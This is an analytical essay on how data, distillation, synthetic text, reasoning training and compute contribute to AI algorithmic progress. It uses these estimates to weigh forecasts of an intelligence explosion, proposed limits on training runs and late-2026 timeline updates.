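Small experiments can also miss real gains from architecture. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) reports on 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion or 2 trillion tokens. One change tested was Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs hid most of the benefit. In the 8-billion-parameter Transformer, Canon layers and a related change to the encoding of word order reduced the training tokens needed to reach the same MMLU score by about 28%, which is roughly a 1.4-fold gain.

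However, the larger experiments also used better text. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the extra tokens or the better text made the benefit visible.

Data still made a large difference for 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training one takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the experiment with yearly recipes. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia results in which training on the company's Nemotron-CC collection gave an average benchmark score 3 points higher than training on DCLM and 7 points higher than training on FineWeb-Edu, two well-known filtered collections. Canon layers raised a similar average by 0.8 points. Nemotron-CC includes web text rewritten by language models, so its advantage does not come from filtering alone.

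Filtering throws text away, which is a bigger drawback for larger models. DCLM's filters keep about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a very large model would have to train on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether unfiltered text would eventually do better.

The researchers drew random samples from Common Crawl, filtered them in five ways and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions. The larger models could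 learn something even from documents with shuffled words, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

But the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the archive. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for frontier pre-training. Using that much compute for four passes through the archive would imply a dense model with about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also compares unfiltered text with only one filtered version and extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

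The compute-equivalent gain from a filter should therefore shrink as budgets grow, and fall below 1 past the crossover. Today's models are probably still well short of that point, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. *TBDFiltering* (2026) gives some support for this at a moderate scale. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection from the same sources.

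### When a larger model supplies the data

Some gains attributed to better data come from uncounted compute. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from answers or word probabilities produced by a large teacher model. Estimates of training compute usually include only the student's training and leave out the compute used for the teacher.

The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model. It kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. If the small loss in performance is ignored and the teacher's training took 100 units of compute, the apparent gain depends on who pays for the teacher:

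| Share of the teacher's compute counted | Total compute for the student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 33 |
| One-tenth, with ten students sharing it | 13 | 7.7 |
| All | 103 | 0.97 |

The first row applies to a company that already owns the teacher model and wants to know how much compute another small model will take. The last row is closer to the compute originally needed to reach that level of ability.

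Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this trade-off with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that ordinary training is better if a developer wants only one student and would have to train a teacher for it. Distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a compute budget that depends on the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well.

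The gains from distillation are also hard to express as effective compute, because distillation mostly helps developers catch up and does little for those building the strongest models. Ho notes that a company whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP can distil it into a cheaper one, but can't expect to get a more capable model by using another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a student.

Better teacher models can still keep small models improving year after year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. If so, part of the growth in compute for large models shows up as greater efficiency in small ones.

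Synthetic text, which one model writes or rewrites to train another, can hide compute in the same way, though the amount varies a lot. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials and mathematics problems. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a mixture of rewritten and original text. It scored 15.3 with rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter model and 14.8 with rewrites from a 27-billion-parameter model.

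The smaller writer model needed about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate the 10.5 billion tokens for one such experiment, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. That is about 14% of the 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP used to train the student model. The larger writer model needed nearly four times the student's training compute. These figures exclude the compute used to read the original pages and to train the writer models.

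*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts the compute used to produce the training text as well as the final training run. Adapting a 1-billion-parameter model to write the text, then generating it, took 27% of the total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Counting only the final training run would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of 1.4 for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one.

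In their 2025 estimate of progress from benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because of this uncounted compute. They still found rapid progress, which suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. But they could exclude only the models they knew to be distilled.

### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

Data, algorithms and hardware all contribute to the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open-source project for training small language models, could train a model in about three hours that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. This cost about $73, roughly 600 times less.

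Byrnes suggests one way to divide the total:

| Cause | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Measured trend of about 30% more operations per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess, informed by published experiments |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and that trend describes the market in general rather than these particular chips. The other three have to multiply to 100, and many combinations do. For example, a factor of 2.5 for algorithms and 16 for data would fit just as well.

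The experiment with yearly recipes allows a rough check of Byrnes's estimates, because its largest budget was not far below the roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP needed to train the *nanochat* model. Changing only the data gave a gain of 12.0, and changing only the recipe gave 3.7, reasonably close to Byrnes's 8 and 5. But changing both gave a gain of only about 15, while Byrnes's two factors multiply to 40. The software factor may also be too high. A commenter on the post listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, a difference of less than a factor of 2.

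The project's records contain a more direct measurement. In March 2026, switching to another dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a gain of about 1.4 times, though the new model scored slightly lower. The switch also brought the cost down to about $48, nearly 900 times less than in 2019. The previous dataset was already carefully filtered, so we can infer little from this about the earlier and probably larger gain from replacing GPT-2's original text.

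### Reasoning training as data

Reasoning training needs problems, a program or model to grade the answers, and often worked solutions. All of these are data, and choosing them well is a large part of the work. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) compares several ways to select worked solutions from a teacher model. Developers can keep only the solutions that end in the right answer, concentrate on problems the student model gets wrong, or use another model to rate the quality of each solution.

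Companies now buy or build much of this material specifically for training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Other companies turn real software into practice environments where a model must reproduce what human programmers built.

The resulting gain is hard to divide between the data and reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the problems would have been little use before researchers had a training method that could learn from them. But the method also needs the problems, so the credit each gets again depends on which is assumed to come first.

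Distillation allows a cleaner test because the training method can stay the same while the data change. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, the gain of at least 4.7 on open-ended mathematics came from the content of the training examples and from the longer answers the model learned to write. The calculation did not count the compute of the larger model that wrote those examples.

The boundary between pre-training and reasoning training is also becoming less clear. Allen-Zhu found that after training on 1 trillion tokens, even 8-billion-parameter models could not reliably answer a very simple two-step question. The models read a few sentences that gave some people's birth years and said that others were born in the same year as one of them, then had to work out one of the missing years. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pre-training, because such skills can be hard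 to teach later. If a developer did this, later reinforcement learning might work better because the pre-training data had changed.

The tenfold estimate for reasoning training covers more than the experimental estimates for the Transformer and Mixture-of-Experts. Gundlach et al. and Tian et al. compared architectures trained on the same text, so their estimates exclude gains from better data. Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate includes the effects of both the new training method and the new problems, graders and solutions that came with it.

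### What developers do not publish

To separate these contributions in a frontier model, an outsider would need to know which base model it started from and how much compute and what data each stage of training used. Developers often don't disclose some or all of this. As a result, Ho and Berg's study includes uncertain pairings of reasoning models with the models they started from.

Public figures on post-training compute are also scarce, as Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter. So outsiders often can't tell whether a better score came from a more efficient method or a much larger reinforcement-learning run.

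Secrecy about data may be the hardest problem to work around, because better pre-training text can raise a model's scores, as reasoning training does. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, a larger model. In that case, some of the apparent gain from reasoning training would come from the compute used for GPT-4.5.

Even a published description of the training data may not show whether a gain came from better data or better algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the difference equally well. Outsiders cannot train another model on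 DeepMind's collection to test either explanation.

Researchers comparing GPT-2 with OLMo-2 could vary the training recipe and the text one at a time because both were public. But the public datasets were mostly different selections from the same web archive. The researchers did not test synthetic text or material commissioned from experts, and leading developers now spend billions of dollars on such data.

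## What does the comparison change in forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters often don't need to know whether a gain came from data or from algorithms. Many of them multiply the yearly growth in training compute by an assumed yearly gain from everything else to get the growth in effective compute, which they project into the future. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The forecasters then estimate how much effective compute a milestone such as automating the work of programmers requires, and calculate when developers will have that much.

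A single large advance makes it hard to choose a yearly gain for forecasts. Suppose reasoning training brought a tenfold gain on top of the usual threefold yearly gain. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow another millionfold, depending on how often such advances occur.

| Assumption | Gain from methods per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a further millionfold increase |
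|---|---|---|---|
| No more tenfold advances | 3 | 12 | 5.6 years |
| One every five years | 4.8 | 19 | 4.7 years |
| One every year | 30 | 120 | 2.9 years |

Measuring progress only over the year in which reasoning models appeared gives the result in the last row, while averaging over five years gives the result in the second. Depending on the period chosen, the same advance brings the forecast forward by about ten months or by more than two and a half years. Adding the jump to a historical average can also count large advances twice, because the usual threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and so already includes the switch to the Transformer.

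### Many small gains or a few large ones

In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that have the same effect as multiplying compute. He said many are equivalent to about 1.2 times as much compute, some to about twice as much, and a few to about ten times as much. He guessed that progress had reached about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold that a 2020 paper by his team had suggested.

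About eight 1.2-fold gains a year would produce that fourfold rate, and so would one tenfold gain every 20 months, but the short-term forecasts are very different. If small gains arrive at random at that average rate, two years of progress will usually be equivalent to using 8 to 33 times as much compute. If only tenfold gains occur, also at random, there is a 30% chance of no progress in two years, a 36% chance of a tenfold gain and a 34% chance of at least a hundredfold gain. A year or two of data is therefore weak evidence of the long-run rate if most progress comes from rare advances.

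Byrnes doubts the fourfold annual figure. Seven years at that rate would make training about 16,000 times more efficient. Allowing for slower progress at first, Byrnes takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000 times. That may be too high, because four years at 1.68-fold and three at fourfold would give about 500. But even 500 is far above Byrnes's own estimate of the gain from the core learning algorithm since 2018. That estimate is less than tenfold, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data.

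Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers include hardware growth that has already been counted elsewhere. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company doubles the number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which looks like a 1.5-fold gain from better software. The company can now do twice as much computation, but multiplying the twofold growth in chips by the 1.5-fold software gain gives a threefold increase. In Byrnes's other example, a new chip supports less precise, faster arithmetic, and engineers adapt the training software to use it. The speedup could be counted once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

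Such gains also have a ceiling, because chips cannot run at more than 100% of their peak speed. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and offers the objection as a guess about what Amodei meant. Amodei's wording gives it some support. Just before giving the fourfold figure, he notes that the 1.68-fold figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, so the fourfold figure may well include them. If it does, a forecaster should not multiply it by the growth in compute.

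Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that progress in pre-training has been uneven. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

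The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Forecasts of OpenAI's progress based on loss alone would have missed the gain from reasoning training and then the acceleration in 2026.

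OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Pachocki attributes the recent fall mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, so it is not purely a gain from methods.

### Self-improvement on a fixed supply of compute

The dependence of large gains on scale matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.

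Epoch AI's newsletter describes the usual model, in which doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r measures the returns to research. With a fixed supply of chips, the number of AI systems doing research grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but 2^r times as many AI systems are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If one doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.75, they take about 14 and 17 months. Published estimates of r include values above and below 1.

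These estimates come from a period when training compute was growing quickly. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Tillman, writing for Forethought, estimated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

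In a September 2026 article, Forethought explains that if methods improved half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r would also halve. It could fall from 1.5 to 0.75, enough to prevent an explosion. But many estimates of r assume that methods improve threefold a year, while Ho's best guess is tenfold. Because r depends on the logarithm of that rate, using Ho's figure would roughly double r, so the two corrections nearly cancel out.

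Tillman argues that dependence on scale could make an intelligence explosion less likely, because it lowers the estimate of how quickly methods improved when compute was constant. But it could also make one more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods useful, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at higher levels, and an explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP might draw on many methods that do not work at 10²⁷. Some measurements support the first argument, though they rely heavily on small, old-fashioned LSTMs. The second is mostly a reason for less certainty, since the undiscovered methods could also be few or weak.

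After studying the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, because progress that existing models attribute to research effort may have come from larger training runs. AI researchers could avoid the need for larger runs by finding methods that bring large gains without more compute, or many smaller ones that add up. Ho thinks this is probably hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already, but does not rule it out for much more capable researchers. Better data might also reduce the need for larger runs. AI systems could perhaps improve quickly just by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning.

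Reasoning training brought a large gain for little extra training compute, but only in models that were already strong. A millionfold gain would require six such advances whose effects multiply.

Training data could also become harder to improve. Forethought notes that developers have so far improved it largely by drawing on human experts and on things people have made, such as software. AI systems that surpass the experts would have to create better examples themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. In the example where r is 1.5, even if every doubling took 50% longer, each would still take 71% as long as the one before.

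Ho sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year if AI automates AI research. Ryan Greenblatt is much more confident of rapid progress. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. That is about five years of progress at 15-fold a year, which Greenblatt takes to be the ordinary pace.

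Greenblatt then estimates that each tenfold increase would provide three times as many copies of the AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improve its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of people in a given profession. A millionfold increase would therefore provide about 700 times as many copies, each nearly four times as fast and 7.2 standard deviations more able. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is only about 5 standard deviations above the median.

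Part of the evidence for the 1.2 comes from reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt treats each step as roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute, but for at least the first step, the tenfold figure is an estimate of growth in reinforcement learning. By Ord's conversion, ten times more reinforcement learning equals only about 2.2 times more pre-training. On that basis, a true tenfold increase in effective compute would bring an improvement of about three standard deviations, at least on contests that suit reasoning training unusually well. Greenblatt says the estimate has huge error bars.

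A tenfold gain from reasoning training may not provide more copies of a model, because the same chips can run fewer copies when answers are longer.

### Limits on training runs

Scale-dependent gains also affect proposals to slow AI development by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in five years would be as effective as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The proposal therefore also calls for restrictions on AI research, although it acknowledges that these would be controversial and normally a bad idea.

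Tillman argues that the limit would work better than this calculation implies, because much of the past gain required larger training runs. If methods improved only half as fast on a logarithmic scale under the limit, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods available at the start, and there would be less need to restrict research.

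The opposite policy, letting compute grow while slowing the search for better methods, would work less well. *AI 2040*, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithms improved more slowly. Tillman expects researchers to find scale-dependent methods anyway, because the advantages of these methods are more obvious in large runs. If the Transformer were still undiscovered, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. On the fitted curves for the two architectures, six further tenfold increases in compute would multiply the Transformer's advantage by between 50 and 190, if the curves held that far.

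These arguments mainly concern pre-training loss. It is less clear how much reasoning training depends on scale. A developer with limited training compute can also still use more compute for each answer.

Pachocki instead proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Such a limit would also cover gains from better pre-training methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Early reasoning training took little extra compute and left pre-training loss unchanged, so neither kind of limit would have restrained it much.

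### Forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters now rely on the overall pace of progress at one company rather than on estimates for individual methods. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

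The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, an increase about 80% as large as METR's estimate. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

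The group's original model expressed milestones as amounts of effective compute, but the update combines that approach with simpler extrapolations. One extrapolation extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) and gives July or September 2027. Another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. When the researchers keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median is February 2027. Less than three months earlier, such an acceleration had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model.

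As with the single tenfold jump, if a few advances caused much of the recent improvement, these extrapolations assume that similar ones will keep arriving. The estimate of the trend is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

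Compute may also have contributed through research experiments, which figures for training runs leave out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If AI tripled effective labour and the company tripled its research compute, progress would triple, but the extra labour alone would raise it only 1.8-fold. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half and favours rules that restrict research compute.

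Mowshowitz agrees with the move towards earlier dates but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more doubtful. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he said they mainly disagreed about whether AI can improve itself by many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and little new real-world data. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%.

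Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
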